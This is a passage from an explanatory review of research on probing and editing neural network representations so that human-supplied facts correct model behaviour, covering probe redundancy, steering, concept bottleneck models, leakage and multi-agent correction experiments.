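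The example makes ordinary probes look slightly worse than they are. A linear probe that starts with both weights at zero would learn equal weights, because weights on identical inputs get identical updates. A probe with random starting weights or several layers may learn unequal weights, and in a real network the copies are rarely identical.

Dropout encourages a probe to use every informative number, and Tucker, Eisape and colleagues correctly argue that a probe which does so must also use the ones the network relies on. But dropout doesn't guarantee that the probe will use them all. If the network relies on a noisy copy, the probe will still give it less weight, and the edit will change it less. A dropout probe may also use numbers that encode something else that tends to accompany the property, and then the edit changes those too.

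### Measuring redundancy

To find out whether real networks store properties more than once, Tucker and colleagues estimated mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the nat, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth 0.69 nats. They split a representation $Z$ into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and defined the redundancy of a property $S$ as

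$$R = I(S, Z_1) + I(S, Z_2) - I(S, Z).$$

If the halves carry separate information about $S$, $R$ is zero. In the grid world with the parent and child, $S$ was the pattern of obstacles in the eight cells around the parent, and $Z$ was 128 numbers from the agent's network. Each half carried 0.7 nats about $S$ and the whole carried 0.8, so $R = 0.7 + 0.7 - 0.8 = 0.6$ nats. Tucker and colleagues write that this "proves" that the network encodes the obstacles redundantly.

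These figures don't quite prove redundancy. Each comes from a method called MINE, which trains a neural network to raise a lower bound on the mutual information, so the true values may be higher. Subtracting one lower bound from the sum of two others doesn't give a lower bound on $R$, which could be zero if the whole representation carried 1.4 nats. This is possible because eight cells, each blocked with a probability of 10%, hold about 2.6 nats in total, and the two halves could describe different cells. Redundancy is still the likelier explanation, because MINE would otherwise have to miss almost half the information.

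Tucker, Eisape and colleagues used the same method on three versions of BERT. The property was each word's depth in the parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's grammatical structure. They split the 768 numbers that represent each word into two sets of 384.

| Version of BERT | First half (nats) | Second half (nats) | Whole (nats) | Redundancy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills in missing words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
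| Answers questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Judges whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

This evidence is stronger because a representation can't carry more information about a property than the property contains. If the halves of the first model held separate information, word depth would have to contain at least 4.8 nats, which takes more than 120 different depths. Ordinary sentences have far fewer. The halves must therefore share information, whatever the true figure for the whole, unless the figures for the halves are too high. They could be, since MINE estimates them from limited data.

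In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) looks for spare copies of a property more directly, by deleting the direction a probe reads and training a new probe on what is left. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could do better than chance. Two larger, pretrained networks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task this way, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. In one pretrained network, deleting a single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the network didn't use the property.

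Training may be able to remove some of the redundancy. *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (2026) describes a language model trained to keep certain features in 16 reserved numbers out of 3,072. Probes restricted to the other numbers suggested that the model had begun to lose its older copies of those features, although some of the information remained.

None of these measurements shows that a particular probe and a particular network read different copies. Showing that requires editing the representation and observing what the network does.

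### The question-answering model that seemed to ignore grammar

The first attempt, by Tucker, Qian and Levy in 2021, gave a misleading answer. They edited the representations of a BERT model trained to answer questions, using sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", each followed by a question about who was desperate. Depending on the parse, either the men alone or both groups could be desperate. The parse trees that the probe read from the edited representations had the intended structure, but the model's answers barely changed, and the choice of layer affected them more than the choice of parse. The researchers suggested that the model might not use syntax, but said they couldn't prove it.

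A year later, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues repeated the test with dropout probes and found that a question-answering BERT did use syntax. Edits towards one parse made the model more likely to include the first group in its answer (the men, in "I saw the men and the women were tall"), and edits towards the other made it less likely. The effect was largest for sentences like this one and smaller for the kinds used in 2021.

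The two papers used different versions of BERT and different test sentences, and the later probes also trained for longer, so we can't attribute the whole change to dropout. The later paper provides a cleaner comparison, because it also tested probes without dropout on the same model and sentences, and their effects were again weak or erratic. On the version of BERT that fills in missing words, ordinary probes for word depth likewise had almost no effect, while dropout probes for the same property had a large one.

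Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better probes don't explain the gain. Longer edits might, because Tucker, Eisape and colleagues matched edits by probe loss, not length. In the example with two numbers, changing both takes an edit 2.8 units long, compared with 2 for changing one. Random damage is an unlikely explanation, since edits towards opposite parses moved the answers in opposite directions. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from changing another copy and how much from changing the same copy more.

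The edits could also correct mistakes. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues wrote 288 prompts in which the verb form determines the answer, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Writing the correct parse into the fourth layer improved the model's answers, usually by more when the probe had more dropout. The correct parses came from the templates that had generated the sentences, so the experiment simulated human correction.

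In the models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the predicted probability by more than 1%, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9. Yet by the estimates above, one of these models carried as much information about word depth as the question-answering model did. This is the best example in these experiments of a property that a probe can detect but the network doesn't use.

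This is still not proof, because these tests used only probes for the distance between words in the parse tree, and the earlier false negative shows how much a result can depend on the probe. One further test was uninformative for the model trained on examples designed to defeat shortcuts. That model already scored 99% on the 486 prompts, so writing in the correct parse could hardly have raised its score. The other model scored 50% by answering "yes" every time, and the correct parse didn't help it either.

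### Why the best probe may give a poor edit

A probe can also give a poor edit even when the network holds only one copy of the information about a property. An accurate probe may use numbers that carry no information about the property if they help it cancel noise in the numbers that do.

Suppose the first number is 1 for a car or −1 for no car, plus the amount of glare in the image, and the second number is the glare alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the property exactly, so the ideal probe has weights in the direction $(1, -1)$. Without glare, an empty road gives $(-1, 0)$ and a car gives $(1, 0)$. The smallest edit that raises the empty road's difference from −1 to 1 adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, producing $(0, -1)$. Half of the edit changed the glare, so a later layer that reads only the first number gets 0 instead of 1. Adding the average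 difference between images with and without a car, which is $(2, 0)$, produces the correct $(1, 0)$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three language models. They compared a series of directions, ranging from a probe that corrects for such noise to the plain average difference, at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The average difference was always the worse detector. For truthfulness, however, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the average difference did. For positive and negative sentiment, the two were about equally effective, so a better detector does not always steer less effectively.

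Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work backwards from the output. They calculated how strongly a language model's predictions respond to a small change in each direction. Most of the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the total, and those directions varied with the text. For a given direction, they split the effect on a concept into three factors:

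- capacity, or how much the output changes at all;
- responsiveness, or whether words for the concept are already plausible at that point in the text;
- alignment, or whether the change favours those words over others.

Low capacity reduced the edit's effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, the edit could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. A person's correction can therefore work in one situation and fail in another, even with the same probe and network.

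Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only directions with high capacity. This improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but lowered detection accuracy from 93.8% to 90.4%. In the example with the stored copies, such a probe would read only the first number, which is the one the network uses, whereas a dropout probe would read every copy it could find. However, the new probes often did no better than the simplest alternative, the average difference.

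Other studies also find that edits based on a probe can fail to change behaviour as intended. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), editing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that probes could read some facts in the middle layers of a language model, but steering worked only in later layers. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), probes could recognise a type of failure in a medical language model, but edits based on them changed its exam accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a direction that perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but adding it made the model invent more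 answers.

### Checking an edit with a second probe

The probe that guided an edit can't be used to evaluate it, since the edit continues until that probe outputs the target value. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore train separate validation probes on different data. Completeness measures how fully the edit shifts these probes' output to the property's new value. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes their output for a property it was meant to preserve. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

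Their test uses sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The target property is whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, and the edit should not affect the representation of "keys". These are results for the last layer of BERT, at each method's best strength:

| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit to the opposite value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
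| Gradient edit (the best of three versions) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Removing the property (the better of two methods) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The gradient edits resemble those of Tucker, Qian and Levy, but limit how far each number can move. These edits changed the subject but also disturbed the other noun. They were the most reliable method in the first nine layers, while the linear edit was the most reliable in the last three. No method was reliable in every layer. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that was more reliable than these on most of its tests, which used two other language models.

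The gradient edits changed BERT's choice of verb most at strengths above their most reliable setting, where they were much less selective. Some of that effect may therefore have come from damage to other properties. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, raise this objection to the method of Tucker, Qian and Levy. It matters for corrections too, because a test that counted only collisions would record a success even if an edit for "car nearby" had also changed the network's representation of the speed limit.

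### Edits outside the normal range

On the 288 prompts, the probes with the most dropout gave worse results when Tucker, Eisape and colleagues continued the edit to the lowest probe loss. They suspect that the edited representations were unlike anything the model normally produces, but did not test this. Alternatively, a probe that receives only a tenth of its input during training may learn the property badly. Tucker and colleagues give that explanation for a similar drop at a dropout rate of 0.9 in their driving experiment.

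*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an edit that produces the right answer through a part of the network that plays no role in normal operation. A small network has three hidden units and answers "A" if their total output is above zero. Natural inputs of class A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and natural inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B representation, $(0, 0, 1, 0)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The first two units still output 0, but the third outputs 0.5, so the network answers "A".

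The side effects of an edit may appear only later. Grant and colleagues add a signal from the surroundings that can trigger a third answer, "C". The signal has to exceed 1.25 to trigger C without the edit, but 0.75 is enough after it. Tests with weak signals would not reveal this change, and no one can test every situation. However, an unnatural representation is not dangerous if the later layers do not respond to the direction in which it is unusual, because the output stays the same.

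Laguna and colleagues use a distance penalty to keep the edit short, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In the example with two copies, $(-1, 1)$ is closer to the original representation than $(1, 1)$ is, but of the two, the network produces only $(1, 1)$ by itself. The risk depends on how far the edited representation is from those the network produces when the person's statement is true.

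Grant and colleagues use that distance to train the edits, with a loss that pulls each edited representation towards the average of natural ones with the intended values. In a language model with seven billion weights, they added a small amount of this loss to the usual one, which trains edits only to produce the right behaviour. The edited representations came closer to natural ones, and accuracy didn't fall. On artificial data, they compared edits trained only for the right behaviour with edits trained only on a modified version of the new loss. Both were more than 99% accurate, but the edits trained on the modified loss had a smaller mismatch with natural representations (0.007 versus 0.032) and transferred better to classes outside the training data. Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller mismatch doesn't guarantee that every hidden route stays inactive.

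*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) edits representations along a curve instead of a straight line. For questions such as "What is four days after Monday?", it fits the curve through the model's natural representations. The resulting answers were closer to the model's normal ones than those from a straight-line edit, which passed through regions that natural representations don't occupy.

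## Correcting image classifiers one case at a time

Image classifiers are the easiest systems on which to test whether an edit helps, because every test image has a known right answer. The experiments below use simulated humans, whose facts come from the dataset's labels.

### Telling a classifier that a picture shows an animal

Tucker and colleagues took a small six-layer network from an online tutorial and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. The network classified about 51% of test images correctly. They trained probes to predict from its third layer whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle, then edited the representations of 1,000 test images to encode the true group. They ran five trials, each with a newly trained network and new probes.

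Accuracy rose to about 53% without retraining the classifier. Edits of 600 steps helped more than edits of 400 or 200. At 600 steps, dropout raised accuracy with linear probes from 53% to 54%. This gain is only ten images in a thousand, but it fits the idea that the network stores the property more than once. Two-layer probes did much better than linear ones, and three-layer probes fell between the two.

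Tucker and colleagues don't report how their edits compare with the obvious alternative of discarding the classes that contradict the stated group. Suppose a network shown a frog gives its highest scores to "truck" (0.35), "frog" (0.30) and "cat" (0.20). Once a person says the picture shows an animal, we can discard the four vehicle classes and take the best remaining class, "frog". This requires no probe or access to the activations. If the person's statement is true, it also can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, because it never discards the right class. An edit could still change a correct "cat" to "dog".

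Discarding classes would have to correct only about one in sixteen of the network's errors to match the three-point gain of the best linear probes, and it may well correct more. An edit could still do better if the later layers used "animal" to reinterpret an ambiguous shape and so stopped confusing some animals with others. It might also sometimes give the right answer despite a false statement, which makes discarding fail every time. Without a comparison of the two methods, the experiment shows that the edit changes the network's answers in the right direction, but not that it is preferable to discarding classes.

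In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the simulated person gets even more help. A model turns the image into a caption, and a frozen text classifier picks the class from the caption alone. On images from the 20 classes with the most errors, adding one concept to each caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on photographs of flowers. But the program simulating the person used the correct class to choose each concept, adding the one ranked highest for that class. Someone who can't name the flower would probably add a less informative concept.

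*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthens the concepts that are present in an image. As a control, it repeats the edit with shuffled labels, which strengthens the same number of concepts but the wrong ones. Any improvement that remains with shuffled labels can't come from what the concepts mean.

*iLens* (2026) extends editing to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words. Its edits follow the gradient through the model's later layers. When computing the edit, it cuts these layers off from the earlier part of the prompt, which can then affect the result only through the edited representation. To replace one concept with another, it first pushes the old concept's probability towards 1% and then the new one's towards 99%. Using the model's own layers to compute the edit reduces the risk of changing a copy of the concept that the model doesn't use.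 But the full model then runs as usual, and its representations of other parts of the input may still encode the old concept.

### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues put a number on how much a network benefits from corrections, which they call intervenability:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L_y(M(x),\, y) - L_y(M_{k+}(z'),\, y)\,\right].$$

Here $M$ is the whole network, $y$ is the right answer, and $L_y$ is the loss on the final output. $z'$ is the representation after it is edited towards the stated concept values $c'$ using the distance penalty. The average is over test cases and the possible sets of stated concepts.

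Suppose a correction raises the probability of the right class from 0.4 to 0.8. The usual logarithmic loss then falls from 0.92 to 0.22, a drop of about 0.69. A second correction, in another case, lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, an increase of about 0.41. The loss falls by 0.14 on average, so the network counts as intervenable even though the second correction made the prediction worse.

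A value near zero isn't always a defect. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or the network may already represent them so accurately that a person has nothing to add. The value also depends on which concepts the person states, so it measures the network and the way of correcting it together.

Because the formula is differentiable, developers can train a network to score well on it. Maximising it directly would be a mistake, since a network could raise its score by doing worse without corrections, which increases the first loss. Laguna and colleagues instead minimise the loss after the edit,

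$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,L_y(M_{k+}(z'),\, y)\,\right],$$

and adjust only the weights of the later layers, $M_{k+}$. For each training case, a program states the true values of a random half of the concepts and leaves the rest at the probe's predictions.

After this fine-tuning, the network is no longer strictly frozen, because its second part has learned to respond to edits. The first part, $M_{k-}$, is unchanged, so the probe still fits. This prepares the network for edits much more than training a probe beside a finished network does. In a simple test on synthetic data, corrections remained effective when Laguna and colleagues cut the labelled set to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples.

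### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

The most informative of their tests uses 54,276 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, one per patient. The network predicts whether an image contains any finding at all. The concepts are 13 labels such as fracture and pneumonia, which a labelling program had extracted from radiologists' reports. Laguna and colleagues trained ten networks from different starting points and compared the unmodified classifier with five alternatives:

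- a concept bottleneck model trained from the start;
- a post hoc bottleneck, which replaces the later layers with a predictor that uses only the probe's outputs;
- a classifier fine-tuned for intervenability;
- a classifier fine-tuned to predict the findings as well as the final answer;
- a classifier fine-tuned to take the findings as extra inputs.

The table gives each model's AUROC before any correction. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a finding higher than a random X-ray without one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

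| Model | AUROC without corrections | Effect of stating correct findings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified classifier | 0.789 | No benefit |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.765 | Less effective than in the classifier fine-tuned for intervenability |
| Post hoc bottleneck | 0.801 | Slightly helpful, neutral or harmful |
| Fine-tuned to predict findings too | 0.785 | Ineffective or harmful |
| Fine-tuned with findings as inputs | 0.773 | Ineffective or harmful |
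| Fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.808 | Clear improvement |

The unmodified classifiers, in the first row, did no better when a program wrote the correct findings into them, even though a single fracture is enough to determine the answer. The result was the same on a second set of X-rays, from Stanford.

The probe could read the findings from the representation only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.743, but this can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning left the first layers and the probe unchanged, so the edits were the same before and after, and only the later layers' response to them changed. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers didn't rely strongly on these findings. The classifiers may instead have relied on different copies of the findings from those the probe read, and fine-tuning may have taught the later layers to use the probe's copies. These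 experiments used linear probes, and a test with dropout probes would help to separate the two explanations.

Since the findings nearly determine the target, the later layers could also have succeeded by learning a simple rule, that an edit towards any finding means "yes". The network would then be using the edit as a new input, without needing to combine it with information from the image. A better test would use a target that a doctor can't infer from the findings, such as whether the patient will need intensive care.

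Even without corrections, fine-tuning improved the classifier from 0.789 to 0.808 and made its predicted probabilities more accurate. On photographs of birds, however, the fine-tuned network was noticeably less accurate than the original until it received corrections.

### When the concepts leave something out

Laguna and colleagues built two synthetic datasets to test when editing an ordinary network works better than using a concept bottleneck model. In the first, 30 yes-or-no concepts fully determine the answer. Corrections helped the bottleneck model considerably more than the ordinary network, but fine-tuning brought the ordinary network up to about the same level. In the second, the answer also depends on 90 unrecorded concepts. The ordinary network did better than the bottleneck model on this dataset, and fine-tuning made corrections more effective and kept its lead.

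The reason is that the second part of a bottleneck model receives only the concepts. If the concepts are complete, correcting all of them gives that part everything it needs. But if two bird species share every recorded attribute and differ only in leg length, corrections can't distinguish them. An ordinary network can still use leg length, because an edit changes the stated properties and leaves most of the other information in the representation.

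Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, measured the cost of missing concepts by deleting most of them from two standard datasets, one of 200 bird species and one of 50 animal species. They also tested concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a whole vector computed from the image, so that extra information can pass through. These are accuracies before any correction:

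| Dataset | Concepts available | Concept bottleneck model | Concept embedding model | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | All 112 | 71.0% | 76.7% | 71.2% |
| Birds | A quarter | 56.5% | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| Animals | All 85 | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.2% |
| Animals | A tenth | 76.3% | 90.1% | 89.3% |

The bottleneck reduces accuracy by almost nothing when every concept is available, but by 15 percentage points when only a quarter of the bird concepts are. A person would then have to make many corrections just to match an uncorrected network without a bottleneck.

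On the full set of animal concepts, Laguna and colleagues found that corrections helped even unmodified networks, and that fine-tuned networks overtook the bottleneck model. One network classified a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting attributes such as "fierce" and "timid" changed the answer to "grizzly bear". False edits also changed the answer, turning a correct "grizzly bear" into "polar bear".

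These results have the same gap as the CIFAR-10 experiment. The animal dataset records attributes by species, so every photograph of a grizzly has the same 85 values. The usual version of the bird dataset also records attributes by species. A lookup table could therefore rule out every species that lacks a stated attribute. The X-rays are a fairer test in this respect because their labels describe individual images.

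Laguna and colleagues also ran a test on CIFAR-10 with no human labels. A language model proposed 143 concepts, and an image-and-text model judged which ones applied to each picture. Corrections worked on an ordinary classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and worked better after fine-tuning. Editing had a practical advantage here because retraining a network of that size as a bottleneck model wasn't feasible for the team. Some of the "correct" values must have been wrong, however, since the image-and-text model had guessed them.

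### Leakage

The first part of a bottleneck model usually passes probabilities to the second, such as 0.7 for "black wings", and these can encode information beyond the labelled concept. Suppose two species both have black wings. During training, the first part learns to output about 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other, and the second part learns to separate them at 0.8. If a person then sees black wings on a bird of the first species and sets the value to 1, this accurate correction changes the model's answer from the right species to the wrong one.

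Researchers call this leakage, meaning that a concept's value carries information about the answer, or about other concepts, that the concept doesn't contain. It tends to appear when the set of concepts is incomplete, because encoding the missing information in the available concepts' values helps the model predict the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that bottleneck models may make more errors after several corrections, and attributes this to leaked information. Laguna and colleagues also suspect leakage in their post hoc bottlenecks, which performed worse after corrections on the synthetic data with hidden concepts.

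One remedy is to pass on only 0 or 1. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026), this lowered accuracy slightly, from 67.5% to 67.3% on birds and from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10. It closes the channel but doesn't supply the missing concepts that made the channel useful.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the extra information should get through, provided that a correction doesn't disturb it. The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 concepts, plus 500 unconstrained numbers. After ordinary training, this model barely responded to corrections because it could rely on the unconstrained numbers instead. It did respond when training included a penalty for mistakes made with all the concepts corrected, much like the fine-tuning of Laguna and colleagues. It then reached 73.3% accuracy before any correction,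 compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck model designed not to leak, and it also gained more from corrections.

The two models also used the concepts in similar ways. For a given species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two runs of the non-leaking model (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. This is good evidence that leakage needn't spoil corrections on images like those in training, and the gap of 26 percentage points makes a pure bottleneck hard to justify.

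An edited ordinary network is an extreme case of such a design, since nearly everything it computes from the image can bypass the stated concepts. This makes the X-ray result less surprising. As with the model with 500 free numbers, nothing made the unmodified classifiers depend on the concepts until they were trained to do so.

### Correcting some concepts and leaving others

The penalty in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments applies when every concept is correct, but a person will rarely check 50 of them. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, therefore studied what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. They define harm as the rise in average loss after a set of true corrections, which is intervenability with the sign reversed. They prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage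 don't rule out this harm. A model can come as close as we like to meeting both conditions and still do arbitrarily badly after a correction.

Their explanation is that the second part of a model can learn to compensate for the first part's usual mistakes. Suppose the first part tends to miss black crowns in shadow, and a free number encodes the shadow. The second part can learn that "no black crown" together with "shadow" means a crow. Correcting the crown then produces a combination that was rare in training, so the answer may get worse.

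Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With no special training, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. When training included a penalty for errors after full correction, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still raised it above its starting value at some point. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that raises the loss, cut that share to 51.4%, while accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%.

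The percentages make the damage sound worse than it was, because they count any rise in loss, however small. At the worst point in an order, the loss was on average only 0.0054 above its starting value, or 0.0004 with both penalties. But these figures are averages over all the test images, so a correction that looks harmless here could still substantially raise the loss on a particular image. Harm was also greater when the set of concepts left out more of what matters, and most real sets leave something out.

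Correcting one concept can do harm even when the concepts are complete, if the person leaves related ones wrong. For example, birds with black crowns usually have black throats, but a standard bottleneck model treats the two as separate, so correcting the crown leaves the throat unchanged. Park's model assumes that each bird has one of several typical appearances, so a correction to one concept spreads to related ones.

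Suppose a photographed bird is equally likely to have a "dark" or a "pale" appearance. Dark birds have a black crown 90% of the time and a black throat 90% of the time, and for pale birds both figures are 10%. The probability of a black throat starts at 50%. When a person reports a black crown, the probability that the bird is dark rises to 90%, and the probability of a black throat rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$. Corrections were more effective in this model than in the alternatives on all four of Park's main datasets, which included birds and CIFAR-10.

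In the editing method of Laguna and colleagues, by contrast, when a person corrects one concept, the target $c'$ contains the new value for that concept and the probe's existing predictions for all the others. The loss therefore penalizes changes to the throat's old value, even if that value is wrong. Leaving the concepts the person didn't correct out of the loss would let them change, and updating them as Park does would change them in a sensible direction.

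### Corrections on noisy images

Leaked information causes a different problem when an image is unlike the training data, which is when a person's help is most valuable. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to test images and then corrected the concepts. In a plain bottleneck model, correcting every concept removes the effect of the noise entirely, since the second part receives the same values as for a clean image. In a concept embedding model, the corrected vectors still contain information from the noisy image. Even with every concept correct, the model was much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

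Their remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus an adjustment computed from the image, and shrinks the adjustment when the concept's predicted probability is uncertain. It multiplies the adjustment by 1 minus the entropy of that probability in bits, so the model keeps about 71% of the adjustment at a probability of 0.95 and none at 0.5. This works because predictions became less certain on noisy images. With a tenth of the animal concepts available, accuracy on noisy images after corrections was up to about 48% higher than for concept embedding models.

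Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested only models with built-in concepts, but edits to an ordinary network should have the same weakness. If snow on the lens hides a car, the snow has probably also distorted the network's representation of the road and the distance to the junction. Writing in "car nearby" corrects the missing car, but the later layers still use any distorted information about the road and the distance.

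### Which concept to correct first

Checking concepts takes a person's time, so the order matters. The simplest method is to choose at random, and another is to start with the concept the model is least certain about, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared these and several other rules. On bird images, halving the error took 43 corrections in random order and 12 when they started with the most uncertain concepts. The advantage shrank when each correction covered a group of related concepts, such as all the possible wing colours. Halving the error then took 11 of the 28 groups in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty.

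*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also found that every method it tested improved faster with the uncertainty rule. Laguna and colleagues found the same for edits to ordinary networks on the animal images. The order made no difference on their synthetic data, as they expected, because the concepts there are about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

An uncertain concept may have little influence on the answer, so Shin and colleagues also tried ranking concepts by the expected change in the model's output. This was the best practical rule on a set of skin images, though its lead over random choice was smaller there. It requires running the model's second part twice for each concept, or 224 times for the 112 bird concepts. In a bottleneck model, these runs take little time compared with the expert's work. In an ordinary network, each run would need its own edit.

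*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) selects questions separately for each image, which worked better on birds and two kinds of X-ray than using the same questions in the same order every time. One of its examples shows a problem with all these results. For a bird partly in shadow, the selected questions were about the colour of the upper tail and the pattern on the head, which the shadow hid. A program can look up the answers in the labels, but a person looking at the same photograph may be as unsure as the network. Rules based on uncertainty will often select such questions, so their advantage over random choice may be smaller with real people.

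Shin and colleagues also tested a rule that corrects the largest actual errors first. It did exceptionally well on every dataset, but they considered it impractical because it requires knowing the true values in advance. A person who notices a glaring mistake, such as the missed car, and corrects it unprompted comes close to following this rule. If a probe puts the probability of a nearby car at 0.7%, an uncertainty rule would leave that question until almost last.

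## Supplying missing observations to cooperating agents

Unlike a classifier, which gives one answer per image, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it and its partners observe next. An edit therefore has to work over a sequence of decisions. Tucker and colleagues tested this in two small simulated worlds, a road junction where cars must avoid each other and a grid where a parent must find a child. In each world, they trained a team of agents until it almost never failed and froze the networks. They then falsified part of an agent's observation and used a program to write the true fact into that agent's representation.

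They adapted both worlds from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), which introduced IC3Net, a network design for agents that learn to send each other messages.

### Preventing collisions at a junction

In the junction world, cars drive along roads in a grid and choose "go" or "stop" at each time step. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the cars could not see each other, so they had to rely on messages. In the easiest version, a 7×7 grid where two one-way roads cross, cars that could communicate avoided collisions in 93% of episodes, compared with about 30% for cars that couldn't.

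Each of Tucker and colleagues' cars observes its own location and whether each of the eight neighbouring cells is occupied. Up to five cars drive at once, the same limit as in the easiest version. In that version's layout, the two cells just before the crossing touch at a corner, so a car with working sensors observes the other car one step before both would enter the crossing.

Each car runs a small feed-forward network, and all the cars share weights. The network has three layers according to the paper's main text and four according to its appendix. The cars trained for 3,000 episodes, receiving a positive reward for crossing safely and none for colliding. By the end, they collided in less than 1% of episodes.

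The probe was a three-layer network that used the output of a car's second layer to predict whether another car was next to the intersection. A two-layer probe worked about as well. For the test, Tucker and colleagues reduced the traffic to two cars and removed every nearby car from one car's observations. The share of trials without a collision fell to 86%. It probably didn't fall further because the cars often reached the intersection at different times and the other car could still see and stop.

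At every time step, the program supplied the true answer to the probe's question, and 50 gradient updates moved the blind car's representation towards it. Across five separately trained teams, the median share of collision-free trials rose above 99% for every dropout rate from 0 to 0.8, about as good as with working sensors. At a dropout rate of 0.9, it was 94%. The redundancy estimate was positive for this network too, but dropout could improve almost nothing because probes already worked so well without it. Each evaluation covered 100 episodes, which is too few to distinguish no collisions from one in every 50 crossings, but enough to show a clear improvement on 86%.

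This experiment is scored by the number of collisions, so a car that never moved would have a perfect score. Tucker and colleagues don't report how many cars got across the intersection or how long they took. The edits probably didn't just keep the car stopped, because the program also wrote in "no car" when the road was clear. But stopping is usually the right response to another car at the intersection, so braking whenever one was there might have worked as well. Editing would be better than braking if the network had learned which of two waiting cars should go first, but the number of collisions doesn't show whether it had.

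### A parent that has to find a child

In the parent-child world, the fact a person supplies does not determine the action. A parent and a child start in random cells of a 5×5 grid, where each cell has a 10% chance of holding an obstacle. Only the parent can move, and if it hits an obstacle, it can't move again in that episode. The parent observes its own location and the eight surrounding cells at every time step, while the child observes its own location once, at the start. After 20 time steps, both agents get a reward of 1 if the parent is in the child's cell and 0 otherwise.

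The parent may start too far away to observe the child, so the child has to send its location, and it benefits from doing so because the two share a reward. In a related game, Singh and colleagues trained a hidden target that earned reward only until another agent reached it, and the target learned to send nothing. With the shared reward, all five parent-child teams that Tucker and colleagues trained reached a 100% success rate.

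For the tests, the child was always in the upper right corner and the parent always started in the lower left, while the obstacles varied. Tucker and colleagues falsified the child's observation, the parent's observation, or both:

| Fault | Facts supplied by the program | Success without edits | Best success with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child observes that it is in the upper left corner | The child's true location | 0% | Nearly 80% |
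| The parent observes no obstacles | Which of the eight surrounding cells are blocked | About 50% | Higher, but plotted without a stated figure |
| Both | Both | 0% | 72% |

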